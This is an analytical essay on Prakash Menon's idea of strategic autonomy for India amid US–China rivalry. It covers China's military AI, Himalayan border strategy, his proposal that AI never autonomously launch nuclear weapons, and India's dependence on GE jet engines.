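# Prakash Menon on India's choices in the US–China contest over AI and military technology

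## Who Menon is and what he means by strategic autonomy

Prakash Menon is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who writes on how India should act while the United States and China compete over AI, chips and weapons. He was commandant of the National Defence College in New Delhi, which teaches strategy to senior officers and officials, and military adviser in the National Security Council Secretariat, which supports India's top security body. He now directs strategic studies at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, and writes a column for the news site ThePrint. He bases his advice on strategic autonomy, meaning a state's ability to make its own decisions on major issues without binding commitments to another power or heavy dependence on one.

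Menon set out this principle mostly in work written with others. He was one of eight people who spent fourteen months on *NonAlignment 2.0* (2012), a proposed foreign and security strategy for India. The others included the scholar Sunil Khilnani, the former foreign secretary Shyam Saran and the technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani. Menon, Khilnani, Saran and the historian Srinath Raghavan then joined four newcomers for a second attempt, *India's Path to Power* (Aiyar, Khilnani and colleagues, 2021). One of the newcomers was the former national security adviser Shivshankar Menon, who is a different person from Prakash Menon.

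According to the 2021 preface, members need not agree with every line, but all of them "fully endorse the basic principles and perspectives". So it is fair to hold Menon to the principle of strategic autonomy and to the report's general picture of the world. A particular forecast or a sentence about one country is the group's view, and he may have argued against it. His employer, the Takshashila Institution, describes the panel as independent on its page for the report and disclaims the panel's views.

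### From nonalignment to strategic autonomy

Nonalignment was India's Cold War policy of joining neither the American nor the Soviet bloc. In practice, India applied it flexibly, seeking American help against China during the war of 1962 and Soviet protection in 1971 in case China intervened in India's coming war with Pakistan.

The 2012 group took the old name on purpose. Khilnani (2012), in *India should aim to be powerful and set new standards*, explained that the title referred to lasting principles and not to an ideology. These principles were that India should not act on ideas and goals set by others, should widen its scope for strategic autonomy, and should use its growing power to build a fairer international order. But the world now had several centres of power, so staying out of a quarrel between two blocs would no longer be enough. India would have to manage shifting coalitions,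 which the group thought it had already learned to do in its domestic politics.

Raja Mohan (2026) disputes this lineage in *India's Strategic Autonomy and the Politics of Distance from the West*. He dates the idea of strategic autonomy to the mid-2000s and calls it a defensive formula, which India devised to protect its freedom of action as its ties with the United States grew. Both accounts can be true, since India may have had the habit long before it devised the formula. But if Raja Mohan is right, the formula began as a way for India to keep its distance from a friend, and it is not obvious that it suits India when its main problem is China.

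### What the 2012 group advised

The group did regard China as the main problem. The news site Rediff printed the relevant pages verbatim, as Khilnani, Kumar and colleagues (2012), *MUST READ! How India can steal China's thunder*. They wrote that China is the one major power that impinges directly on India's region, and that the gap in strength between the two would probably widen. They argued that India should "hold the line" on the land border and improve its roads and supply lines there. It should also keep, and if possible enlarge, the advantage it then had at sea. They welcomed anything that kept the Chinese navy busy closer to home, such as American deployments in the Pacific, a more assertive Japanese fleet, and stronger navies in Indonesia, Australia and Vietnam. India should sign security agreements with these countries and hold naval exercises with them.

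This involves more balancing against China than the title suggests. Khilnani and colleagues thought Beijing feared India only as a "swing state" that might join China's adversaries. They argued that India should therefore have enough powerful friends to make China careful, but not so many or such close ones that China would conclude India had joined a containment ring for good. China would then have no reason left to court India and might turn openly hostile.

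The group's advice on the United States follows from this. Ashley Tellis, an American scholar of Indian strategy who became the group's most thorough critic, quotes it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nonalignment Redux* (2012). The group granted that India competes directly with China on more matters than with the United States, which makes the United States look like the natural ally. It called that conclusion premature because nobody knew how the United States would respond if China threatened Indian interests, and because an alliance might antagonise China too early. India and the United States might do better as "friends rather than allies". India should use the fact that both powers wanted it, but recognise that it would have to meet its core security challenges alone. The group also allowed that threatening behaviour by one major power could push India closer to another.

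The dispute began at the launch. The Hindu reported that Brajesh Mishra, a former national security adviser, objected in his speech to the advice against taking sides. He said that China wanted to be number one and that India's priority should be a closer partnership with Washington.

### What changed by 2021

In 2021 the second group restated the three principles from 2012, slightly changing the wording of the second. Instead of widening its scope for autonomy, India was now to develop the capacity to secure its own interests "without being excessively dependent on, or restrained by" the capabilities of others. "Excessively" implies that some dependence is normal, and "capacity" shifts the emphasis from how India chooses to what it is able to do.

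That shift fits the gloomier tone of the later text. The 2012 group largely took for granted the economic growth, social inclusion, democracy and liberal constitution that it saw as the sources of India's influence. By 2021 Aiyar and colleagues thought all four were in doubt, and wrote that India itself was what could hold the country back in the coming decade.

They see the US–China rivalry as structural, meaning that it comes from the relative power of the two countries and will not end with a change of president. They also think it differs from the Cold War. China is far more important to the world economy than the Soviet Union ever was, and it still trades heavily with the United States. The competition extends beyond armies to finance, supply chains, technical standards and political values. Other states also no longer have to subordinate their interests to it. This last difference matters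 most for India, because strategic autonomy needs room between the two powers, and there would be much less room if the world were splitting in two.

In this setting, the group defined strategic autonomy as keeping decisions on major issues in India's own hands while working with every other power. Ideally, they said, India would have better relations with both the United States and China than those two have with each other. But they added that India would not matter as much to either country as the two matter to each other in the foreseeable future, so it should build as many other relationships as it could.

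The group's tone on China hardened. In the spring of 2020 Chinese troops had occupied ground on the Indian side of the Line of Actual Control, the disputed line that separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory, and soldiers died there for the first time in 45 years. The group now wanted India to reset its policy to a "live border", depend less on China economically in critical sectors and find outside partners who could check Chinese behaviour. They called the United States a critical partner, though they worried about relying on American arms, and said that the Quad, its grouping with India, Japan and Australia, would last and should take on maritime security. But they insisted that China is mainly a continental problem, which no naval coalition can solve, and that India therefore needs working relations with Russia, Iran and even Turkey.

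The group also argued for openness to trade, which a reader might not expect from the title *NonAlignment 2.0*. India had withdrawn from negotiations over the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade pact that includes China, and had raised its tariffs for four years running. The group asked India to return. They wrote that self-reliance should mean prosperity in a global economy, not autarky, and that strategic autonomy should come from being competitive.

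### Is autonomy the right aim?

Swaminathan Aiyar, an economics columnist (not Yamini Aiyar, a co-author in 2021), thinks the 2012 group chose the wrong goal. He published his reply, *Indians haven't learnt to think strategically in terms of foreign policy*, on his site, Swaminomics. He argues that a country could maximise its freedom of action by refusing all relations with other countries, but it would then be a pariah. With every trade agreement and every seat in an international body, a country gives up some autonomy in exchange for rules that leave it better off. In his view, successful states maximise their interests through many alignments at once.

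This is a fair criticism of the 2012 wording, because the group did write of "maximum strategic autonomy" and of maximum options. I think it is a weaker criticism of what they meant, and Aiyar's own best example shows why.

South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong opened their economies while India pursued self-sufficiency, and their wealth, he writes, gave them "more true freedom of action than India", which continued to depend on food aid. This is an argument for autonomy in the sense of being able to act, rather than being free of obligations, as a pariah state is. The 2012 group also wanted India to have more options so that it could develop, and favoured an open economy as the way to get them. The 2021 group made this explicit by asking India to rejoin a trade pact, so it plainly did not count every binding rule as a loss of autonomy. Swaminomics and the two reports therefore disagree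 mostly about the term "strategic autonomy".

### Is India strong enough to stay unallied?

Tellis made a deeper objection, arguing that the 2012 text's advice contradicted its analysis. He admired much of the text, especially its account of the Chinese threat.

Tellis begins by separating ends from means. Every state wants to protect its territory and make its own decisions, so the goal of strategic autonomy does not distinguish India from other states. Nonalignment was distinctive in its method, which he sums up in the group's own phrase, "the avoidance of sharp choices". Tellis judges the method by its results and thinks it fails. He argues that trade enriches China faster than India, and that China turns part of the gain into military power. India cannot leave the trading system without hurting itself, and it cannot push China out. It must therefore tie itself closely to friendly powers,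 so that they gain more together than China does. India could do without them only if it mobilised its own resources on a large scale, and he saw little in its coalition politics to suggest that it would.

Tellis also doubted that India would get help when it needed it. The 2012 group treated India's value as a potential partner as leverage, but he called it an asset that would decay if India never committed. He recalled 1962, when India had to scramble for support in the middle of a war.

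Tellis (2025), in *Multipolar Dreams, Bipolar Realities*, renewed the case with numbers. China's economy is now almost five times the size of India's. If India grows at 6 percent a year until 2050, which he considers realistic, its economy will be a little more than four times as large as today. China's would still be slightly less than twice the size of India's if it grew at only 2 percent a year, and about three times the size if it grew at 4 percent. India comes close to parity only if it grows at 8 percent for twenty-five years while China grows at 2 percent. Tellis concedes that such projections are crude, but reversing the result takes unusual assumptions about both countries' growth. He concludes that India needs an outside ally and should practise "soft bandwagoning" with the United States.

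The two sides are closer than their titles imply. Tellis asks for joint contingency plans, shared intelligence, more American weapons and regular consultation, but not for a treaty. The 2012 group wanted security agreements with half of China's maritime neighbours, and the 2021 group wanted outside balancers and a larger Quad. The two sides disagree about whether India should make firm preparations with Washington before a crisis, and the answer depends on how China and the United States would behave.

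The 2012 group feared that an early commitment would provoke China. Tellis answered that China was already trying to encircle India, so restraint achieved nothing. The 2020 clash can support either view. China moved even though India had no alliance, which favours Tellis. But the 2021 group listed India's growing closeness to the United States among the things China had reacted badly to, and on that reading the clash supports the 2012 warning.

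Tellis wrote in 2012 that American support for India in a conflict with China would be "all but guaranteed" if the two countries had built a strategic partnership beforehand, because American credibility would be at stake. The group doubted this, and its doubt looks better founded now than it did then. By 2025 Tellis himself was warning that a nationalist administration might punish India for its other friendships, and he cited Donald Trump's threat of an extra 10 percent tariff on countries that side with BRICS, the grouping that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. A government that quarrels with India over tariffs might still help it in a border war, but the quarrel does show that years of partnership give India less of a claim on Washington than Tellis had supposed.

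The reports are weaker against another part of Tellis's 2025 argument. Aiyar and colleagues argued that a prime objective of Indian policy should be to strengthen the drift towards a multipolar world, one with several powers of comparable weight. Tellis replies that diplomacy cannot produce such a world, because new poles appear when states accumulate power at home. On his figures, only the United States and China will be in the top rank in 2050. The 2021 group's case for coalitions of middle powers does not answer this objection, since such coalitions may be useful to India but will not make it a pole.

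Saran replied to the critics in March 2012 in *An India allying with none* (Saran 2012). He argued that outsiders should not determine decisions on India's vital interests, and that no Indian government since the Cold War had discarded nonalignment. This answers the charge of nostalgia, but the piece came out before Tellis's paper and does not address whether India is strong enough. Menon agrees with it only on the principle he shares with Saran.

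### A forecast from 2021, tested

Events have since cast some doubt on one of the 2021 group's predictions. The group wrote that the US–China confrontation would last but could include periods of détente, which would limit India's ability to use the tension between the two powers, or outside help, to resist Chinese pressure. This prediction is a line in a chapter, not a basic principle, so Menon is responsible for it only as one of the group's eight members. The assessments of 2025 and 2026 that follow are by other writers, not Menon.

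Relations between the United States and China did ease. In October 2025 Trump described the two countries as a "G2". Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI after a summit in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, where, according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, they discussed joint guardrails for AI. The group had expected any easing to involve shared problems such as climate change, and had ruled out the two powers running the world together. *Not Pawn or Proxy, India Must Rise as the Third Pole*, an opinion piece in The Quint, took the G2 talk seriously and warned that India would lose its diplomatic leverage if it seemed to be turning from a partner into a proxy of either side.

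India's standing in Washington fell in the same period. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil. *India's strategic autonomy needs a reset*, a May 2026 opinion piece in The Pioneer, argues that the tariffs and Trump's warnings over BRICS have "made India compliant".

The order of events counts against the forecast, because the tariffs came before the G2 talk. Chellaney (2026), in *Washington's India Reset*, dates the decisive break to May 2025 and Operation Sindoor, India's military response to a terrorist attack that he attributes to Pakistan. On his account, the trouble between India and the United States had other causes and did not depend on a US thaw with China. One piece of evidence for the forecast is that China bought more Russian oil than India did and drew no matching penalty. This suggests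 that Washington has less use for a counterweight to China, though it could equally reflect China's greater power to retaliate.

The forecast was about resisting China, and there is even less evidence on that. India and China agreed in October 2024 to ease the standoff that had begun in 2020, while the US–China rivalry was still intense. Chellaney says that strains with Washington helped bring about the agreement, citing two American legal cases, one over a plot to kill a Sikh separatist in New York and one against the industrialist Gautam Adani. The Adani indictment came a month after the agreement, so it can hardly have been a cause. Relations between India and China have improved further since. India may have achieved this by skilful hedging, or it may have settled for what it could get because it had few other options. As long as China does not press hard, nobody can tell how much leverage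 India has lost.

In the ideal triangle of 2021, India would have better relations with both the United States and China than they have with each other. The outcome has been worse than forecast. India has repaired some of its relations with China, but its relations with the United States have deteriorated, while the United States and China have drawn closer. The group had noted that India does not control US–China relations, which means that India can lose this position without making a mistake.

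A long thaw between the United States and China would also weaken Tellis's case for leaning on Washington, which assumes that the United States keeps competing with China and therefore wants India strong. If that interest fades, India would gain less from committing to Washington, and less from its older tactic of letting both powers court it. India would then have to rely more on its own economic and military capacity, as the 2021 group advised. By Tellis's growth figures, building that capacity will take decades.

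## China's military modernisation and how Menon would answer it

How much military capacity India needs depends mostly on what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), could do to it. Menon expects the PLA to seize small areas of mountain territory rather than fight a large war, and he wants India to be able to do the same in return. He treats new technology as helpful in this but not decisive. Other Indian writers think he badly underestimates what the PLA is building.

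### What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

Chinese planners describe their modernisation in three stages. A mechanized force relies on engines and armour. An informatized force connects its weapons through sensors and networks, and tries to deny the enemy information while protecting its own. ThePrint explains that this second stage added cyberspace, space and the electromagnetic spectrum to the domains of land, sea and air. In the third stage, intelligentized warfare, AI and autonomous systems drive sensing, decisions and operations. According to IDSA's *The PLA and Intelligentised Warfare*, a December 2022 commentary from a defence think tank in New Delhi, China's 2019 white paper placed such warfare "on the horizon". The PLA wants to be an automated and computerised force by 2027, its centenary, and modern in every respect by 2035.

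The Takshashila Institution, Menon's employer, examined China's progress in military AI in *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a January 2026 piece that he did not write. University researchers with military ties have built intelligence tools on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. These tools use public sources, intercepted signals, satellite images and agents' reports to produce assessments and early warnings for commanders. Other Chinese research uses machine learning to sort radio signals and choose how to jam them in real time. In PLA concepts, AI will also find the weak points in an enemy's network and recommend precision strikes on them.

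Most of this is research and experiment, and it is hard to tell how much ordinary units have. The Takshashila Institution sees a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what PLA writers expect. It thinks these writers often treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience, which may hide problems in training and in getting the services to fight together. Chinese writers also disagree about how much to rely on AI. Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly at a PLA armoured forces academy, argues that working with machines makes soldiers more efficient but that winning still takes human initiative and creativity. An article in the PLA Daily said ChatGPT could help with basic tasks such as data analysis and decision support. Chandramohan (2026), in *China's Military Purges*, adds that Xi Jinping's removal of senior officers raises doubts about whether the PLA can run complex operations.

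### What Menon has written about it

Menon has written little about intelligentized warfare, at least under that name. Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* page lists many of his columns from 2023 and 2024, and the word appears in none of the titles or opening lines there. The columns cover drones, nuclear missiles, Gaza, military pensions and a Chinese road near the Siachen Glacier.

Menon comes closest to addressing China's military modernisation when he writes about drones. *India can be a major drone hub* (Menon, 2024) argued that small platforms are increasingly replacing big ones on the battlefield, because a swarm can overwhelm the defences of a ship or a tank. Menon granted that small drones cannot carry the more lethal missiles, so he wanted India to have both large and small ones. The column mentions China only as a supplier of drone parts.

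Menon sets out his general view of military technology in a 2023 column for ThePrint, *India must prepare for these 3 wars before tackling China, Pakistan threat*. He starts from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, who held that a leader's first task is to recognise what kind of war he is entering. Menon writes that war is always organised violence for political purposes, while warfare is the set of methods, which change all the time as people and technology change. On this view AI belongs to warfare. It can alter how the PLA fights without altering China's aims, which Menon thinks are one of the main limits on a war with India.

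The other main limit is the nuclear shadow, meaning that nuclear weapons on both sides restrict how much conventional force either can use. Menon sorts India's possible wars into nuclear, conventional and non-conventional, the last being mostly insurgencies supported by a neighbour. He says these can all merge into one another and all take place under this shadow. He considers the return of large-scale war in Ukraine a poor guide for India, because there a nuclear power invaded a country without nuclear weapons. He also dismisses American terms such as "grey zone" and "hybrid" warfare as distractions from the nuclear limit.

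Menon gives three reasons to doubt that China will launch a large offensive:

- China does not need much land. Its aim is to make India spend on the mountains what it might otherwise spend on a navy that could threaten Chinese energy supplies in the Indian Ocean.
- Even if an offensive succeeded, the PLA would struggle to hold ground across the Himalayas, and the effort would take away from the force it can use over Taiwan.
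- A large offensive might put nuclear weapons on alert, and somebody might then use one through accident or misjudgement.

He expects "territorial capture in calculated doses" instead. ChinaTechNews' August 2026 opinion piece *Why India isn't China's priority* supports him, calling the Himalayas a secondary theatre for Beijing, partly because China's main strategy documents do not name India as a threat. That omission is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since Chinese troops crossed the Line of Actual Control (LAC) in 2020, a year after one of those documents came out. But they did so in small steps, as Menon would expect. In November 2024, weeks after India and China agreed to ease their standoff, he still wrote that India could not depend on Chinese goodwill along the border and should brace for aggressive moves.

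### The 2021 group's plan for the border

The fullest version of his answer is the "Hard Power" chapter of the 2021 report. A group wrote the chapter, but Menon probably contributed a lot to it. He was the only general in the group, the chapter links to his paper on reorganising the forces into joint theatre commands, and several of its arguments reappear in his 2023 column.

Aiyar and colleagues thought China could threaten India on land in two ways. One was salami slicing, taking territory in steps each too small to justify a war. The other was a major offensive to capture the Depsang plain in Ladakh, the Buddhist centre of Tawang in India's far north-east, or the Siliguri corridor, the narrow strip that joins the north-east to the rest of India. They thought salami slicing more likely, because China had preferred it so far and it carried less risk of nuclear escalation. They still wanted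 India's strategy to cover the worst case, a war with China and Pakistan at once.

The group did not accept that firepower will simply replace soldiers. They argued that bombardment from a distance can coerce an opponent, but only temporarily unless troops follow up on the ground. In the north the purpose of military power is to control territory, which takes infantry supported by surveillance, artillery and aircraft. Against Pakistan they preferred aircraft, missiles, artillery and special forces to massed troops, because India needs to punish terrorism quickly and these do that better.

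The group also used this contrast to decide where the soldiers should come from. If China's aim is to make India spend heavily on defending the mountains, raising new forces for the north gives China what it wants. The group proposed instead to move existing troops from the Pakistan front, where most of India's military strength remained even though India regarded China as the greater threat. They would break up the strike corps, large formations kept for major offensives, into divisions and brigades. They said that force between nuclear-armed states can only create better conditions for diplomacy, and that the army had been slow to give up the idea of a "big fight".

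The group wanted an offensive posture at sea alongside active defence on land. India has the better geography in the Indian Ocean, which China's trade and energy imports have to cross, and the group suggested using an advantage in one domain to offset an opponent's move in another. They wanted India to explore operations short of war against "soft targets" at sea. The idea makes sense as deterrence against a large offensive but is less convincing against salami slicing. Interfering with Chinese shipping over a lost ridge would be a big escalation, and the economic pressure would take longer to work than the PLA needs to dig in.

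### A seizure on the LAC, step by step

For small seizures, then, India would have to rely on the other part of the plan, which the group called "quid pro quo" action. The group did not work through an example, so the following one is hypothetical.

Suppose a hundred Chinese soldiers walk onto an empty ridge that both armies patrol, put up shelters and start building a track back to their own road. No Indian government would start a war over the ridge. But if India does nothing, it loses the ridge, and China learns that the next one will be easy to take.

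India has to notice a Chinese move before it can respond, and surveillance and AI help most with this. Krishnan (2026) writes in *India bets big on domestic drones for future warfare* that the 2020 standoff exposed how hard it is to keep constant watch over such a large area. Drones, satellites and ground sensors can cover more of it than patrols can, and software can search the data they collect for anything unusual, such as new tracks or a larger camp. Lt Gen Dinesh Singh Rana, who formerly commanded the corps responsible for the LAC in Arunachal Pradesh, said in February 2026 that a cheap, locally made AI tool had helped the army predict and stop an unusual Chinese move there. MyInd's *Army used AI to predict and stop Chinese move along LAC* (2026) and The CSR Journal's *Indian Army Utilizes AI to Counter Chinese Action Along LAC* both relied on Rana's own account for this claim.

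Somebody must then decide whether the soldiers are a patrol that will leave or a garrison that will stay, because sensors can show how many there are but not what their orders are. The 2021 group wanted the corps commander, the general in charge of that stretch of border, to have the power to react as soon as he recognises a seizure, because every day of delay helps the side already on the ridge. It also wanted political leaders to set the aims and limits of any use of force. The two demands are compatible only if the cabinet, which cannot leave the choice to an AI system, decides in advance which places he may take and which weapons he may use.

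The commander now sends a brigade-sized group, perhaps a few thousand soldiers who already live at high altitude and do not need weeks to acclimatise. They occupy an empty height elsewhere that China would mind losing, rather than attack the ridge. AI can help choose the height and plan the supplies, but soldiers have to climb it while the PLA is watching. BasisPoint Insight's *Meeting China's Militarisation of AI* warns that AI-enabled sensors and drones could let the PLA react faster while keeping fewer visible troops on the LAC. If Chinese commanders see the brigade moving, they can reach the height first or jam its radios. Better surveillance on both sides therefore makes both the original seizure and India's reply harder. That is a reasonable trade for India, which mostly wants the line to stay where it is.

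Both sides then hold what they have taken, through the winter if necessary, until diplomats arrange a swap. India did something like this in August 2020, when its troops occupied heights south of Pangong Lake in Ladakh. Both armies pulled back from that area the following February. But India can trade a matching seizure only once. After it gave up the heights, Chinese troops went on blocking Indian patrols at Depsang until the agreement of October 2024.

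### Would technology decide the war anyway?

Pravin Sawhney, editor of the defence magazine FORCE, thinks Indian generals are preparing for the wrong war. M. M. Naravane, a former army chief, had written that nobody can really predict the character of future wars. Sawhney replied in FORCE's *China is the Threat* that the US military had understood their character since 2010, that India faces an unprecedented threat of war from China, and that the Indian Army is oblivious to it. In another version of the article, The Wire's *Eight Reasons Why General Naravane Is Wrong About the Future of War*, he complained that Naravane dwelt on separate weapons platforms, which Sawhney called inconsequential, and passed over present and future technologies.

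Sawhney was not answering Menon, but his argument exposes a gap in Menon's. The nuclear shadow may keep a war small without helping India win it. If the PLA can jam India's radios, blind its drones and cut a corps headquarters off from its brigades, it could win a small war quickly. India could not safely enlarge the war to reverse the result, so the nuclear shadow would then work in China's favour. The distinction between war and warfare does not resolve this problem. Menon's better reply is the 2021 group's point that a brigade without radios still holds its mountain position, and the PLA would have to send soldiers to remove it.

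The nearest thing to a test came in May 2025, after terrorists killed 26 civilians in Kashmir. India struck nine camps in Pakistan on the night of 6–7 May, and the two countries fought until 10 May. Pakistan, which buys most of its imported arms from China, used Chinese fighters and missiles. Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) cites accounts that at least 125 fighter jets were in the air on the first night, staying at long range from each other. General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, admitted tactical mistakes and "some losses" of aircraft. Pakistan and others claimed India lost five or six, but The Wire's *From the Technological POV, Was Operation Sindoor a Success?* says the number can't be settled on current information.

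India did better after that. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account, which draws heavily on Indian officers, India hit Pakistani air defences, command centres and airfields, and shot down at least five jets and an early warning aircraft. Pakistan sent over 600 drones at one point, largely to saturate and map India's defences. The Indian Army and Air Force had linked their air defence networks, and together they shot down most of the drones. Upgraded old guns, which the army had waited years to replace, were a cheap way to shoot down small drones. So swarms may be less overwhelming than Menon suggested in 2024, at least against a defender with a good air defence network.

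Menon wrote in 2023 that a terrorist attack could draw India into a conventional war with Pakistan, and that the risk of nuclear use would limit the war's intensity and length. That forecast holds up well, and the 2021 group's advice to rely on firepower against Pakistan also looks sound. But the fighting suggests that the nuclear risk leaves more room for force than people used to think. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that both sides now treat air strikes, once a serious escalation, as normal, and *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* finds that India raised the intensity of its response over the three crises from 2016 to 2025. If the limit on force keeps rising, the risk of nuclear use offers less protection against a large Chinese attack than Menon's column implies.

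Sawhney can point to the first night of Operation Sindoor, when long-range missiles and the networks behind them mattered more than numbers. The Wire's *Operation Sindoor How India's Gamble Backfired and Made It More Vulnerable* argues that the fighting exposed India's limits in air, land, space, cyber and electronic warfare, and that Pakistan will fix its own weaknesses faster because China will help. Tarapore (2026), in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*, also thinks the conflict revealed operational problems that would matter most against the PLA.

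Indians disagree about how much China helped Pakistan during the fighting. In July 2025 Lt Gen Rahul Singh, the deputy army chief, said that China had given Pakistan all possible support and used the conflict as a "live lab" for its weapons. The New Indian Express' *Congress questions ex-CDS remarks on China-Pakistan ties during Op Sindoor* (2026) reports the opposition Congress party's complaint that Chauhan, by then retired, had said the opposite in August 2026. If Singh is right, India has already fought part of the Chinese system, but if Chauhan's account is closer to the truth, the fighting is better evidence about Chinese equipment than about the PLA.

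In either case, neither side tried to take territory, which Chauhan himself gave as one reason there was room for conventional operations. The fighting therefore supports Sawhney on the air and electronic battle. Manoj Joshi, an analyst at the Observer Research Foundation, also judges India to be clearly behind China in military AI. But the fighting did not test Menon's claim that holding mountains takes soldiers. The two views overlap in practice, because a forward brigade that has to seize a height within hours needs radios that survive jamming and some defence against drones. Without them, the 2021 plan would depend on the PLA not using its best tools.

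### Keeping AI away from the nuclear button

Menon made his most specific proposal about military AI in a ThePrint column of 16 May 2023, *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch*. He wanted India to declare to the world that it would not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. According to an unsigned paraphrase on Bharat Express under the same title, the background to his argument is that AI, hypersonic missiles and other new technologies could threaten the survival of India's arsenal. This matters especially to India because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it must be able to absorb an attack and still retaliate.

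Bharat Karnad, a member of the group that drafted India's nuclear doctrine, attacked the proposal in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*. He argued that AI is still in its early stages and that even the United States and China do not yet know what it can do for their forces, so India would be giving up leverage before it had acquired any. He thought India had done this before, when Nehru's campaign against nuclear tests led to the 1963 ban on atmospheric testing and left India with only the more expensive option of underground testing. He also doubted that other countries would follow India's example.

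Much of this does not apply to Menon's proposal. Karnad describes a ban on AI anywhere in India's nuclear forces, but the declaration in Menon's title covers only autonomous launch. India could still use AI to read satellite images or protect its missiles, and Bharat Express paraphrases Menon as wanting India to build new technologies into its arsenal. The test ban is not a close parallel either. India needed tests to develop its weapons, but a country that plans to retaliate only after an attack gains little from a machine that can fire within seconds. Automatic launch might help if an attack killed India's leaders, but Menon has a different remedy for that danger. In a 2024 column, he urged India to prepare an airborne command post, which would help human commanders survive.

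Karnad's argument about India's influence is stronger, because other states could not verify the declaration and it would not oblige them to do anything. A commenter on his post complained that Menon's only stated reason was that the United States had already made such a promise. Menon does not appear to have replied to either of them.

Others have since moved closer to his position. Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) recommends that no country include lethal autonomous weapons in its nuclear force. The UN General Assembly addressed human control of nuclear weapons in resolution 80/23. South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* connects the resolution with India's long campaign to take nuclear weapons off high alert.

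China's arsenal has been moving the other way. Ashok Kantha, a former Indian ambassador to Beijing, writes in Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India* (2026) that neither country made nuclear threats in 2020, when both had similar doctrines and kept warheads apart from missiles. He now sees China shifting towards "early-warning counterstrike", or firing back after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon also estimates that some have a yield of under 10 kilotons, which would suit limited use. That estimate undercuts another position Menon held in 2023. By Karnad's account, Menon argued that India does not need tactical nuclear weapons, partly because he accepted China's word that it has none.

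The same shift makes his worry about AI more serious. Leaders whose forces fire on warning have only minutes to decide, so China's leaders are more tempted than India's to automate the decision. An Indian declaration would do little to reduce that temptation unless China made the same promise.

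## Technology partnerships and the risk of dependence

Menon wants India to take American technology while it is available, but he expects Washington to withhold the most important parts. Until India can make its own military equipment, it will rely on suppliers that answer to another government. He mainly proposes that India reform its research and industry so that it can make the technology no other country will sell it.

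### How buying a weapon creates dependence

India designed its light fighter, the Tejas, and the state-owned company Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL) builds it, but the engine comes from GE Aerospace in the United States. Business Today's *Re engining the Tejas Mk1A* (2026) explains that the designers tailored the airframe to the dimensions and performance of GE's F404 engine. Fitting another engine would mean redesigning much of the aircraft, so India could choose among suppliers only before it fixed the design.

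GE then delivered the engines late. HAL had ordered 99 in 2021 for $716 million. Javaria Rana (2026) reports in *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters* that the first arrived in March 2025, a year after HAL was due to hand over its first aircraft. By June 2026 GE had delivered six, and one of those had failed inspection. HAL invoked a damages clause against GE, yet in November 2025 India had ordered another 113 engines from the company for about $1 billion. Meanwhile, the air force had only 29 of the 42.5 fighter squadrons it is supposed to have.

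Engine deliveries have picked up since. Hindustan Times' *GE Aerospace to deliver 5 more engines for LCA Mk-1A* (2026) puts the year's total at 20 if the December batch arrives. HAL has promised the air force 16 to 18 jets by the end of March 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *First lot of delayed light combat aircraft by March* (2026).

Dependence continues after delivery because an engine needs parts and overhauls for as long as it flies. GE Aerospace (2026) is helping the Indian Air Force set up a depot that should end its reliance on overseas repair centres for the F404. That would save time, though the depot will presumably still need parts from GE.

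Export controls, the government rules on which foreign buyers may receive a technology, make India dependent on the supplier's government as well as the supplier. GE cannot share drawings or production methods with HAL unless the US government agrees, and the government can refuse, delay or attach conditions. Technology transfer, which means sharing the knowledge needed to make a system rather than just selling the system, is meant to reduce these risks. But a company can learn to assemble an engine without learning to make its hardest parts or design the next one.

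### The safeguards the 2021 group proposed

Aiyar and colleagues saw the United States as a critical partner and accepted that India might need American arms to offset a stronger China. They noted that India already relied on the United States for intelligence and military doctrine as well as hardware, especially at sea. They asked whether this reliance created new vulnerabilities, and whether equipment and ideas suited to the Indian Ocean met India's needs on a mountain border.

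Until India can meet its own needs, the group wanted it to keep its suppliers competing with each other and to build much stronger counter-intelligence. The group did not explain why counter-intelligence was needed, but the reason is probably that a partner that supplies a country's sensors, networks and intelligence also learns a great deal about that country's forces.

Competition among suppliers helps a buyer much more before a purchase than after it, as the F404 shows. India has a better chance with the engine for later versions of its planned stealth fighter, the Advanced Medium Combat Aircraft (AMCA). *Rolls-Royce, Safran vie for India’s next-generation fighter engine* (Pasricha, 2026) describes two European companies competing to offer more know-how. Rolls-Royce has proposed full technology transfer with Indian ownership of the intellectual property, and Safran of France promises "a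 complete transfer of technologies". India should discount these offers because they are sales proposals, not contracts. Still, GE made no comparable offer when it had no competitor.

### Menon's test of American trust

Menon wrote about GE's more powerful F414 engine, which India wants for the next version of the Tejas, the Mk2, and for the first AMCAs. His ThePrint column, *General Electric jet deal will be a test of India-US trust*, came out shortly before Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Washington in June 2023.

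Menon recalled that the 2012 Defence Technology and Trade Initiative had transferred very little technology, mainly because of American domestic law. In 2022 India and the United States announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) to remove the same obstacles, and they launched it in early 2023. Menon reasoned that the United States would set aside its fears of losing intellectual property only for a large strategic benefit. Releasing an advanced jet engine to India would therefore show that it valued a stronger India against China more than it had before.

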